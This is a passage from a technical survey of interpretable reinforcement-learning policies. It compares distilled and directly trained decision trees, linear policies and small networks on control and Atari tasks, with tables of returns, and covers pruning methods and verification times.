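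Summing the return lost through the student's own actions ranks the two policies correctly, because an agent that moves right still has time to turn around. VIPER's weights are cruder because they depend on the worst action in a state, not the action the student takes. Moving down from an ordinary cell ends the episode without reward, so almost every cell gets the same weight, and going left still looks better under these weights.

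Small trees are especially exposed to this problem, as VIPER's tree was on Topin and colleagues' road with potholes.

### Why VIPER's weights need discrete actions

On CartPole, a Q-network outputs one value for each of the two pushes, so finding the lower one is trivial. On HalfCheetah, an action consists of six torques, each within a continuous range, so finding the lowest value would require solving a separate optimisation problem for every recorded state. That value would also be a poor guide to the tree's likely errors, because the worst torques might overturn the robot in almost any state, while a regression tree is usually off by a moderate amount.

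Some networks are trained with a policy gradient and have no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This works for a short list of actions, but continuous policies usually draw their actions from a normal distribution. Its log-density keeps falling as the action moves away from the mean, so it has no lowest value unless the actions are bounded.

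Marton and colleagues treat VIPER as inapplicable to continuous actions. Apart from the weighting of states, though, the procedure still works if each leaf stores the average of the network's actions in its region. Bastani and colleagues extracted such a tree for HalfCheetah, without reporting how they weighted the states. It scored 4,014, 4% below the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, made up of 4,878 tests and 4,879 leaves that each store six torques. The linear policy that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained with a gradient method reached 4,149 on HalfCheetah with 102 weights, which suggests that the constant leaves, rather than the task, made the tree so large.

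A decision tree can be much smaller if its leaves hold linear formulas. For a cart and pole with a real-valued force, Bastani and colleagues copied a controller from the linear-quadratic family into a tree with one test and a linear formula in each of two leaves. The tree earned the maximum return of 200, and they proved that it brings the system to rest from any state close enough to the target. The original controller needed a model of the physics, which adds to the design effort.

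To distil a tree, the designer has to supply a good teacher and fix the tree's maximum size and the form of its leaves. CART then chooses the tests and the layout.

### Soft trees and the loss at hardening

A soft tree needs no teacher, because it replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability:

```
probability of the first branch  =  1 / (1 + exp(−α·(w·s − b)))
```

In a differentiable decision tree, every state follows all paths, and the output is the average of the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A small change in a test's parameters w or b changes the output only slightly, so gradient methods work. But each test combines all the state variables, and a reader has to consider every path. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore harden the tree after training.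 They keep only the variable with the largest weight in each test, replace the gradual transition with a step, and make each leaf always take its most probable action.

Marton and colleagues print a soft tree for CartPole, and its first test shows how much hardening can discard. In the notation used earlier for the cart and pole, Silva and colleagues' rule would change it as follows:

```
soft:       −1.14·x − 0.30·v + 0.94·θ + 0.11·ω + 0.99
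hardened:   −1.14·x + 0.99 > 0,    that is,    x < 0.87
```

The hardened test uses only the cart's position, although the pole's angle had almost as large a weight. Which variable the test keeps also depends on the units. If the designer measured position in centimetres instead of metres, its weight would be 100 times smaller and the test would keep the angle.

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees on four tasks with discrete actions, including tracking spreading wildfires with two drones and fighting a small battle in the video game StarCraft II.

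| Task | Soft tree | After hardening | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The soft trees performed about as well as the networks on every task. Hardening them barely lowered the return on CartPole, but on LunarLander it turned a positive return into a negative one. The hardened trees still did better than trees that Silva and colleagues had fitted to recorded actions, which scored 66 on CartPole and −281 on LunarLander.

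The researchers recommend policy gradients over Q-learning for training soft trees. They analysed a chain of four states in which the tree must set one threshold, ideally at 2.5. Q-learning settled at five different thresholds, only one of them correct, while the policy gradient settled only at 2.465.

With real-valued actions, hardening a soft tree often reduces performance much more. Paleja and colleagues trained a soft tree with two leaves, each outputting a constant force, to balance an inverted pendulum on a cart. The tree earned the maximum return of 1,000 before hardening and 5 after. The soft tree can control the cart smoothly by blending its two forces into any force in between, whereas the hard tree can only switch between them.

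### Passing gradients through hard choices

Paleja and colleagues keep the tree hard throughout training to avoid hardening it at the end. Each test in their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) compares one variable with a threshold, and each leaf has a linear formula for each action. The tree is symmetric, and the designer sets the number of leaves and the number of variables in each formula. Training determines the variables, thresholds and coefficients.

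Gradients get past the hard choices with a device known as the straight-through trick. Suppose a test can use the pole's lean or its swing, and the current weights are 2 and 1:

```

lean     swing
weights                                2.00     1.00
softmax (weights made into shares)     0.73     0.27
choice used to control the robot       1        0
shares used to compute the gradient    0.73     0.27
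```

The robot acts on the lean alone, but the gradient is computed as if the test had used a weighted mixture of lean and swing. If giving the swing more weight would help, its weight gradually rises until it exceeds the lean's, and the test then uses the swing instead. The same method is used to choose between the two branches and to select the variables in each leaf.

These gradients belong to a blurred version of the tree, so nothing guarantees that following them improves the real one. The returns during training, however, always come from the hard tree. The effect is easiest to see with formulas that use all the variables, because the hardened soft trees and the ICCTs then have exactly the same form and number of leaves:

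| Task | Soft tree | The same tree, hardened | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander | 289 | −127 | 301 |
| Lane keeping | 470 | −39,826 | 477 |
| Single-lane ring | 120 | 98 | 121 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,244 | 640 | 1,249 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,011 | 246 | 994 |

The ICCTs are hard trees of the same form and perform well, so the hardened trees perform worse because of how they were trained, not because of a limit of the form.

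Performance also depends on the details of the trick. Paleja and colleagues tried Gumbel-softmax, a common alternative that adds random noise to the choices. With one variable in each formula, the return on lane keeping fell from 438 to −853.

### Results on six tasks

Four of the six tasks involve driving. In lane keeping, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. In the two ring tasks and on the figure-eight road, it controls one car among simulated human drivers and has to keep traffic flowing smoothly. The next table gives average returns over five training runs. Its last column uses the best of three network sizes for each task.

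| Task | State values | Actions | DAgger tree, constant leaves | ICCT, constant leaves | ICCT, two variables per formula | ICCT, all variables | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 1 | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 185 | 192 | 258 | 301 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 12 | 1 | 395 | 374 | 459 | 477 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 44 | 1 | 122 | 121 | 122 | 121 | 122 |
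| Multi-lane ring | 66 | 2 | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,240 |
| Figure-eight road | 28 | 1 | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 994 | 1,104 |

The ICCTs have at most 16 leaves. With two variables per formula, they perform 14% worse than the best network on LunarLander, 4% worse on lane keeping and almost as well elsewhere. The traffic tasks have the most state variables, yet even trees with constant leaves perform about as well as the networks there, so the number of variables alone does not determine how large a tree must be.

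Two of the paper's headline figures overstate the trees' advantage. The first, a return up to 33% higher than the baselines, comes from the multi-lane ring and compares the best ICCT with the average of all three networks. Against the best network, the gain is about 3%. The second is a 300- to 600-fold reduction in parameters. The two-variable ICCTs have 29 to 205 parameters and the largest networks more than 67,000, but the networks did not need that many. A network with 222 parameters scored 289 on LunarLander, and one with 1,021 scored 1,078 on the figure-eight road, so the trees' advantage lies much more in their form than in their parameter count.

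One path through an ICCT for LunarLander, with one variable per formula, reads as follows:

```
if    the left leg is off the ground
and   horizontal velocity > −0.07
and   angular velocity > 0:

      main engine   =  2.1·angle + 0.2
      side engines  =  9.8·angle − 0.5
```

A person can compute this action with three comparisons and two multiplications, and can see that both engines respond to the craft's tilt.

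### More variables or more leaves?

Paleja and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of variables per leaf formula separately on LunarLander. With eight leaves, the return rose from 190 with one variable per formula to 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. With two variables per formula, increasing the number of leaves from two to 32 raised the return only slightly. A tree with 32 constant leaves scored 192, about the same as a tree with a quarter as many leaves and one variable per formula.

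Using more variables did not improve the return on every task. On the figure-eight road, it fell from 1,089 with two variables to 994 with all 28. Any two-variable policy can be reproduced with all 28 by setting the extra coefficients to zero, so the best 28-variable policy cannot be worse. The drop must come from training or from chance differences between runs. Limiting the number of variables can therefore make a good policy easier to find as well as easier to read.

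These choices affected safety in ways that return did not fully reflect. Paleja and colleagues also trained policies to drive on a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, with 19 state values and two actions. A tree with four leaves and two variables per formula had the highest return, 911, and made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. A tree of the same size with one variable per formula scored 859, 6% less, but made 30 unsafe lane changes. A network with 46 parameters scored within four points of the best tree but made 13 unsafe lane changes.

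### Refitting the tree after every batch

Linear leaves require the reader to do arithmetic, so other researchers have looked for better ways to train trees with constant leaves. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), which uses gradients without passing them through the tree:

```
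start with one leaf that gives every action equal probability, then repeat:

1. run the tree for 10,000 steps
2. estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out
3. for every visited state, take the tree's action probabilities and
   shift them towards the actions that turned out better
4. fit a new tree to the shifted probabilities with CART
5. keep the new tree only if it improves the training objective
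```

A neural network supplies the estimates in step 2 but is not part of the final policy. Every ten rounds, the algorithm tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and it returns the best copy at the end. The designer fixes only the maximum number of leaves, since CART can change the whole layout in each round.

This freedom requires a lot of data. A neural network's weights retain what it learned from earlier batches, but DTPO builds each tree from the latest batch alone. If the batch is too small to represent the previous tree's behaviour, the new tree loses that behaviour. Vos and Verwer used 1,500 batches, or 15 million steps, and recommend batches of 50,000 steps for harder tasks.

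They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks with discrete actions, allowing each tree 16 leaves. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), and PPO, a policy gradient method, provided a second neural baseline. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole, pole starts hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
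| Pendulum, two fixed torques | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 0 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Frozenlake, 12×12 grid | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

VIPER trains its tree to imitate a teacher network, so the tree's performance is limited by the teacher's. The teacher never learned to cross the 3D grid, and neither did the tree, while DTPO came close to PPO. On the pendulum, VIPER's teacher and PPO both did well, but DTPO did not. VIPER's tree reached a return of −207 with 16 leaves, so at least 421 points of DTPO's shortfall come from its training rather than from the size of its tree.

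The size a tree needs also varied widely. In a separate test that took the best of six runs, four leaves were enough for a near-optimal return on CartPole, but the version in which the pole starts hanging down needed at least 64. Vos and Verwer expect that DTPO would be relatively easy to adapt to real-valued actions, but did not test this.

### SYMPOL

SYMPOL, a method from Marton and colleagues, trains hard trees with constant leaves and handles real-valued actions. Like ICCTs, it uses the straight-through trick. It stores a weight and a threshold for every state variable at every test, so training can change which variable a test uses. For a continuous task, each leaf holds an average action, and training adds random variation around it for exploration.

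Hard trees are unstable to train because a change in the first test can send every state down a different path. Marton and colleagues introduced several measures against this:

- The number of steps between updates starts small, for fast early learning, and doubles seven times during training.
- The amount of data behind each gradient grows at the same rate, which makes later updates less noisy.
- Weight decay, a constant pull towards zero, keeps the choice of variables and the contents of the leaves from becoming fixed too early. It does not apply to the thresholds.
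- A full-sized neural network estimates the value of states during training, so the small tree only has to choose actions.

Removing any one of these measures lowered the average return.

The designer sets the maximum depth. Marton and colleagues used depth seven, which allows 255 nodes, and then removed tests whose outcome was already determined by an earlier test or by the variable's range. This reduced the trees to 50.5 nodes on average without changing the policy. The table compares these trees with trees distilled from a network and with hardened soft trees.

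| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth eight | Soft tree, hardened | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| MountainCar, real-valued force | 94 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum, real-valued torque | −323 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |
| Average number of nodes | 50.5 | 291.6 | 16.5 | not applicable |

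On the pendulum, SYMPOL's trees had 56 nodes on average and did far better than distilled trees with 388, but still fell well short of the network. None of the trees learned to land the spacecraft in LunarLander. Constant leaves are probably not the reason, because Paleja and colleagues' tree with 32 constant leaves scored 192 on the version with real-valued thrust, and SYMPOL's LunarLander trees were nearly as large, with about 28 leaves.

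On the pendulum with two fixed torques, VIPER's 16-leaf tree scored −207, which also beat every tree with real-valued torques in Marton and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different teachers and training budgets, so the difference may have several causes. One likely cause is that a small tree can more easily copy a network limited to two torques. If so, a designer who wants a tree with constant leaves may do better to restrict the teacher's actions from the start, although this produces the jerky control described earlier.

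SYMPOL's MountainCar tree is easy to understand. It pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed until the car can climb out of the valley. The tree uses the car's position mainly to determine how hard to push.

Reading a tree also revealed that an agent had learned the wrong goal in DistShift, a grid task in which it has to avoid lava and reach a target. SYMPOL's tree solved the task, but its tests showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the target and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with neural policies. A new tree trained with random positions contained tests for the target itself and solved the changed tasks. DistShift has discrete actions and inputs such as "lava ahead", which make a test much easier to interpret than a threshold on a joint velocity.

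### Several torques at once

Both of SYMPOL's continuous tasks have only one action value. When a task has several, the trees in these studies use the same tests for all of them, and each leaf holds a complete action, which can multiply the number of leaves. If each of HalfCheetah's six torques depended only on the angle of its own joint, and four levels per torque were precise enough, six separate trees would need 24 leaves in total. One shared tree would need a leaf for every combination of levels, or 4⁶ = 4,096.

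Averaging several trees is another way to get finer actions from constant leaves. Marton and colleagues propose this for future work on reinforcement learning, and Marton (2026) develops such ensembles for tabular data in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. Adding trees makes the actions more precise but the policy harder to follow, because the reader has to combine the outputs of more trees.

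Linear formulas in the leaves avoid this growth in tree size, because a single leaf could hold all six one-variable formulas in the HalfCheetah example. A more flexible tree, with 16 leaves and two variables per formula, would still take little work to simulate. A person could find one action with four comparisons and 12 multiplications, compared with 102 multiplications for a linear map, but reading the whole policy would mean going through 15 tests and 96 formulas. Paleja and colleagues did not test their trees on HalfCheetah or any other task with more than two action values, so the return of such a policy is unknown.

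## Large comparisons of return against policy size

Studies of tree policies measure size in different units. Marton and colleagues count nodes, Vos and Verwer count leaves, and Paleja and colleagues mostly count parameters. None of these units allows a fair comparison of trees, linear maps and small networks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler and colleagues proposed two measures that apply to every kind of policy and used them to compare about 40,000 policies.

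### Rewriting every policy as plain code

Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks that already performed well into linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small networks. They then rewrote each distilled policy as a Python program that carries out simple operations one at a time, which they call unfolding. They ran the programs and recorded the time per action and the size in bytes. They used time per action to approximate the work of calculating one action by hand, and size to approximate the work of reading the whole policy, which are Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

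The linear policy for MountainCar shows why unfolding matters. The state consists of the car's position x and velocity v, and the car can push left, coast or push right. The policy gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. With invented coefficients, it can take two forms:

```
array form    scores = W·[x, v] + b
              action = the one with the highest score

unfolded      left   = −1·x − 40·v − 0.5
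              coast  =  0·x +  0·v − 0.2
              right  =  1·x + 40·v + 0.5
              action = the one with the highest score
```

In array form, a numerical library computes all the scores in a single call. Each call has a fixed time overhead, and the processor does many multiplications at once, so this policy's six weights take almost as long to process as the 102 weights of a linear policy for HalfCheetah. A tree written as nested if-statements doesn't get this speedup. Kohler and colleagues therefore object to an earlier speed comparison of networks and logic rules, because the network could use array operations or a graphics processor while the rules ran one at a time. Unfolding removes the array operations, so every multiplication adds to the measured time, as it would for a person working by hand.

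The unfolded version also lets a reader simplify this policy. The scores for left and right are always opposite numbers, so one of them is at least 0 and the policy never coasts. It pushes right if x + 40v + 0.5 is positive and left otherwise. Unfolding does not make this simplification, so the two measures describe the policy as written, which may be much longer than the shortest program with the same behaviour. Neither measure accounts for whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

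### 40,000 policies on 16 tasks

The 16 tasks come from classic control, MuJoCo and Atari. For the Atari games, the policies receive lists of objects instead of images. The students learned to imitate trained networks from a public collection, using methods such as DAgger. No tree had more than 128 nodes. Kohler and colleagues publicly released a selection of the resulting scripts as the *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Zoo*, sorted by task, kind of policy and size.

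No kind of policy offered the best combination of return and simplicity on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong. The LunarLander result fits Paleja and colleagues' finding that trees land better when the formulas in their leaves combine more variables, since a network computes weighted sums of variables directly.

Some of the readable policies solved HalfCheetah, which in this literature means that their average return passed a fixed threshold. Gymnasium's threshold is 4,800, while the SAC networks in Mania and colleagues' comparison reached about 11,500, so a policy can solve the task and still have a much lower return than a good network.

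None of the readable policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. Seaquest's object list contains 180 values, over ten times as many as HalfCheetah's state.

### Does a larger state require a more complicated policy?

Kohler and colleagues also examined which properties of a task best predict how long its policies take to compute an action. The number of state values was the best predictor, with about 81% of the total importance.

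A linear policy has one weight for each pair of a state value and an output, and the first layer of a network has one for each pair of a state value and a hidden unit, so both grow with the length of the state. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021), a study of small policy networks, reports that a network with two hidden layers of four units has 41 weights on Pendulum, 122 on HalfCheetah and 508 on Ant, whose states have 3, 17 and 111 values. The hidden layers are the same size in all three, so nearly all of the growth comes from the longer input. An oblique tree also grows with the state, because each test has a weight for every state value. Of these policies, only an axis-aligned tree can ignore most of the state, because each of its tests uses a single value.

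The 81% figure therefore shows that most kinds of policy take longer to compute when the state is larger, but not that the behaviour itself has to be more complicated. On Paleja and colleagues' traffic tasks, with up to 66 state values, even small trees with constant leaves performed about as well as networks.

All the policies for a task share the same number of state values, so the 40,000 policies provide only 16 independent observations of that number's effect. Seaquest and HalfCheetah also differ in many other ways, including action type, input type and number of training runs, since Kohler and colleagues ran far fewer repetitions on Atari.

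### What distillation may have missed

The failure on Seaquest may be due to a representation gap, with a 128-node tree being too small for the game. Alternatively, a good small policy may exist that imitation is unlikely to find because the policy does not resemble the teacher. The teacher may also use information in the image that the list of objects leaves out. More runs would help only if the failures were due to chance, because every run has the same teacher and objective.

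One way to separate these explanations is to train policies of the same form directly on reward. There is some evidence that this works for networks. *Efficiently Learning Small Policies for Locomotion and Manipulation* (2022) trained a single model that generates policy networks of many different sizes. On simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, it produced small networks that reached up to 90% of peak performance, with about as much simulated experience as one ordinary network needs. The 90% figure applies to the favourable cases, and the small networks were not necessarily small enough to read. Still, the result shows that small networks can be obtained without distilling a large teacher.

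Random search offers a similar check for linear policies because it needs no teacher. A comparison limited to distilled policies can show what a policy class can achieve, but not whether a failure is due to the class or to the distillation.

### Trees with up to 1,024 leaves

Ringer and Tokic allowed much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves each, and built them with a distillation method from Kohler and colleagues' earlier work. The table shows their average returns on the tasks with real-valued actions, each followed by the spread of the returns.

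| Task | State values | Action values | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 1 | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees lost little return on the first four tasks, but 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. On Walker2d, the robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. If both policies lasted the full 1,000 steps, they earned 1,000 points each for staying upright, which leaves 815 for the tree's walking and 2,917 for the network's. The tree's total return of 1,815 still passed the threshold of 1,500 that Ringer and Tokic set for solving the task.

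Both difficult tasks have more state values and more action values than the others, so the table cannot separate the two effects. The number of action values is a plausible cause because each leaf stores one complete set of six torques.

A percentage loss also depends heavily on the teacher, so a tree extracted from a stronger teacher can score higher and still show a larger percentage loss. The HalfCheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted lost only 4%, but its teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's teacher. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored about 1,000 points higher than Bastani and colleagues' tree, with roughly a fifth as many leaves.

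The tree is still an inefficient way to reach this return. It stores up to 1,023 tests and 6,144 torques, while the linear policies from random search averaged almost exactly the same return (5,024) with 102 weights each.

### Pruning by use and return

The size of a distilled tree is a poor guide to how large it needs to be. Ringer and Tokic found that a tree for CartPole keeps growing if the size limit allows it, although a much smaller tree would be enough. On MountainCar with discrete actions, the trees stopped growing at 340 leaves even when the limit was 2,048.

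They therefore tried three ways of pruning the trees. The first cuts off everything below a given depth. The second stops splitting where nearly all the recorded states call for the same action. The third, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), performed best on most tasks. It removes the parts of the tree that the agent rarely uses and checks the return after each cut:

```
repeat until no further cut is acceptable:

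1. run the tree and count the visits to each node
2. remove the k least-visited nodes
   (k is at first about the square root of the tree's size)
3. merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action
4. measure the return of the smaller tree
5. if the return is at least R_min, keep the smaller tree
   otherwise undo the cut and try each half of the batch separately
```

The return check is necessary because a rarely used branch may be essential. A branch that recovers from a dangerous tilt, for example, might be used only once in an episode. The minimum acceptable return depends on the previous tree:

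```
R_min  =  min( max(R_previous − Δ, floor), ceiling )
```

Suppose the original tree scores 200. The user allows a loss of 5% per cut (Δ = 10) and sets the floor at 70% of the original score, or 140. The ceiling is the original score minus Δ, or 190. If the previous tree scored 185, the next one must score at least 175. If it scored 145, the next one needs only the floor of 140. If it scored 230, perhaps through luck, the ceiling keeps the requirement at 190. The rule prevents sudden drops, but the return can still fall to the floor over several cuts. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the lower of R_previous − Δ and the floor, which would let the return fall below the floor.

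On CartPole, DACP reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance. Merging leaves probably helps less with real-valued actions, because two leaves rarely store exactly the same average torques.

### Why did 32 leaves beat 126?

On most tasks, the return stayed fairly level at first and then fell sharply once the tree became too small. LunarLander with real-valued thrust did not follow this pattern:

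| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

Noise is one possible explanation. A landing earns a high score and a crash a low one, so the average mainly reflects how often the craft crashes. If a landing were worth 250 points and a crash −100, the trees with 126 and 32 leaves would land in about 75% and 88% of episodes. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations between episodes, the 43-point difference has a standard error of 55 with ten episodes per tree and 18 with 100. Ten episodes would give almost no evidence of a real difference, while 100 would make chance an unlikely explanation for this one pair.

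But the 32-leaf tree has the highest return among its neighbours, and picking the best result from a noisy series overstates how good it is. DACP also selects for lucky measurements, because it keeps a tree in the series only if its measured return is high enough. Comparing groups of trees is fairer. Ringer and Tokic list five trees with 116 to 126 leaves, whose returns average 148, and five with 29 to 33 leaves, whose returns average 187. All five smaller trees beat all five larger ones. This suggests a real difference, although the listed trees are a selection and each is a pruned version of another.

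Ringer and Tokic attribute such improvements to overfitting. A large tree may contain branches that fit chance patterns in the teacher's records, and removing them could help the tree handle new states, an effect known as regularisation. This could also explain why their tree for the discrete version of LunarLander beat its teacher. But overfitting alone doesn't explain the dip, because the original tree with 1,024 leaves had the highest return of all.

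Another possibility is that branches depend on one another. One branch might tilt the craft to correct its course, and a second might straighten it again. Removing only the second would cause crashes, but removing both might be harmless, so the return would fall and then recover as pruning continued. To find out, researchers could retest every tree on many new episodes and repeat the pruning from several independently distilled trees.

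### Pruning without measurement noise

When a task has a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, a model checker can compute a policy's value without running test episodes. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses this to shrink decision trees. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree whose value from the starting state is guaranteed to be within ε of the best possible.

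In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and 10% of its moves make it slide south. An earlier version of the tool represented the optimal policy with a tree of 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that have no effect, such as those in states the robot never reaches, reduced the tree to 21 nodes without making the policy worse. Allowing the probability of success to fall by up to 0.001 reduced it to five nodes, two of them tests. The five-node policy sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. This route is slightly worse than the best one because going up risks repeated slides into an obstacle.

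With a tolerance of 0.01, nearly half of the benchmark tasks needed only a single-node tree, which recommends the same action in every state. These trees get some help from a default rule that picks an available action at random when the recommended one is unavailable. Even so, the result shows that a large tree for an optimal policy can consist mostly of details that hardly affect the policy's value. It also suggests that many of these benchmarks are too easy to show how much return is lost by using a small tree.

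On HalfCheetah, researchers still have to estimate the return from episodes and accept some noise.

### How long does verification take?

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to using them. If readable policies are faster to verify, they would have a practical advantage even when nobody reads them.

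Kohler and colleagues measured verification times only for the small networks in their comparison, and the larger ones took longer to verify. This supports using size as a proxy within that class, but it does not show whether a tree is faster to verify than a network.

Bastani and colleagues compared a decision tree with a neural network on Atari Pong, using object positions as inputs. At five randomly chosen states, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the policy chose a different action. The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds per state for their 769-node tree. For a separately trained network, a specialised solver took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The results for the tree were also much more precise.

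The advantage depends on the size of the tree. A 7,967-node tree that the same researchers trained with DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state, longer than the network's fastest time. The network and the trees were also different policies, so some of the difference could come from their behaviour.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, removed this ambiguity by converting networks into trees that choose the same action in every state. Each hidden unit in their networks outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The tree first tests which units are above zero. Given those results, the network's outputs are linear in the state, and further tests find the largest output. The conversion skips any test whose result follows from earlier ones.

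Chang and colleagues then used the same solver to check whether each version would reach its goal from every state in a given starting range. The tree was up to 21 times faster to verify on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole. But when the solver processed the whole episode at once, both versions soon became impractical to verify. On MountainCar, verification exceeded the 60,000-second limit for episodes longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. On CartPole, neither version could be verified beyond ten steps. The larger speed-ups came from a method that works through the episode in short stretches and overestimates the set of reachable states.

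The network and the tree behave identically, so these speed-ups come entirely from the way the policy is written. The tree is no easier to read than the network, because its tests use the same weighted sums, and a person would still have to work out what each sum means.

The method may also be hard to extend to tasks with more inputs. Chang and colleagues' upper limit on tree size grows with the width of each hidden layer raised to the power of the number of inputs. For each layer, doubling the width multiplies this limit by 4 on MountainCar, which has two inputs, and would multiply it by 131,072 on HalfCheetah, which has 17.

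## Experiments with images: policies built on objects and named concepts

The Atari trees in Kohler and colleagues' comparison received lists of objects, so something else had already turned each image into meaningful numbers. A designer who starts with camera images also has to build that step, which determines how much of the policy a person can read and accounts for much of the design effort.

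### From a frame to a decision

A rule over raw pixels fails Lipton's requirement that inputs make sense to people, because the same pixel can show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. Even a simple rule such as "move up if the ball is above the paddle" cannot be written briefly in terms of pixels. If the ball and the paddle can each be at 150 heights, the pixel tests have to distinguish 22,500 combinations of positions.

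Systems for image-based tasks therefore split the policy into stages. The example below follows one frame of Pong through these stages, using invented coordinates. The vertical coordinate y increases downwards from the top of the screen.

```
1. frame       210 × 160 pixels × 3 colours = 100,800 numbers

2. objects     ball       x =  92,  y =  84    (one frame earlier: 88, 82)
               paddle     x = 140,  y = 110    (one frame earlier: 140, 110)
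               opponent   x =  16,  y =  82    (one frame earlier: 16, 80)

3. relations   paddle.y − ball.y      =  26
               paddle.y − opponent.y  =  28
               ball velocity          =  (4, 2)

4. rule        if paddle.y − ball.y > 8:  move up
```

A reader can understand the rule because every name in it refers to something on the screen. But the reader has to trust stage 2, which is usually a neural network, although a program can also search the frame for shapes and colours. Many of the Atari experiments avoid this problem by using OCAtari, which reads the objects' positions from the game's memory almost without error. Their results show what a readable policy can do with nearly perfect object positions, which no camera provides.

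### Rules over objects and their relations

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, which learns a policy as a set of weighted logic rules. In GetOut, one of their test games, a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. Two of the learned rules, in plain words, are:

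```
weight 0.57    jump       if an enemy is close to the agent
weight 0.29    go right   if the agent has no key and the key is to its right
```

Each condition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "Close", for example, depends smoothly on the distance between two objects, so gradients can adjust the weights. To find the rules, NUDGE needs a trained neural agent as a guide:

```
1. start with rules that name only an action and the types of object involved
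2. extend each rule by one more condition, in every allowed way
3. score each new rule:
      agreement with the network's actions / how often the conditions hold
4. keep the k best rules and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds
5. train the weights of the collected rules on reward
```

The division in step 3 stops very general rules from winning just because they nearly always apply.

The weights are an essential part of the policy, and a reader who sees only the rules would miss them. In Loot, a game about collecting keys and opening chests, setting every weight to 1 lowered the return from 5.66 to 0.51, about the level of random play.

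NUDGE coped well with changes to the games. With five enemies in GetOut instead of one, it scored 3.6 without retraining, while a neural agent scored −20.9. In another game, a fish has to eat smaller fish and dodge bigger ones. When the researchers changed the goal to eating green fish and dodging red ones, they only had to replace one condition in the rules.

They also gave the rules descriptive names, which can mislead. One printed rule for the fish game is called "up to eat", but it applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent and the agent should therefore dodge it.

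*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses decision trees instead of logic rules. Its agents, called SCoBots, follow the four stages of the Pong example. The first concept bottleneck contains only objects and their properties, such as position, size and colour. The second applies human-chosen functions to those objects, such as distance and velocity. A small neural network learns to act on the resulting values, and VIPER then distils the network into a tree.

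Without the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine Atari games, but the networks did clearly worse on only one. Unlike a network, an axis-aligned tree cannot subtract one position from another by itself.

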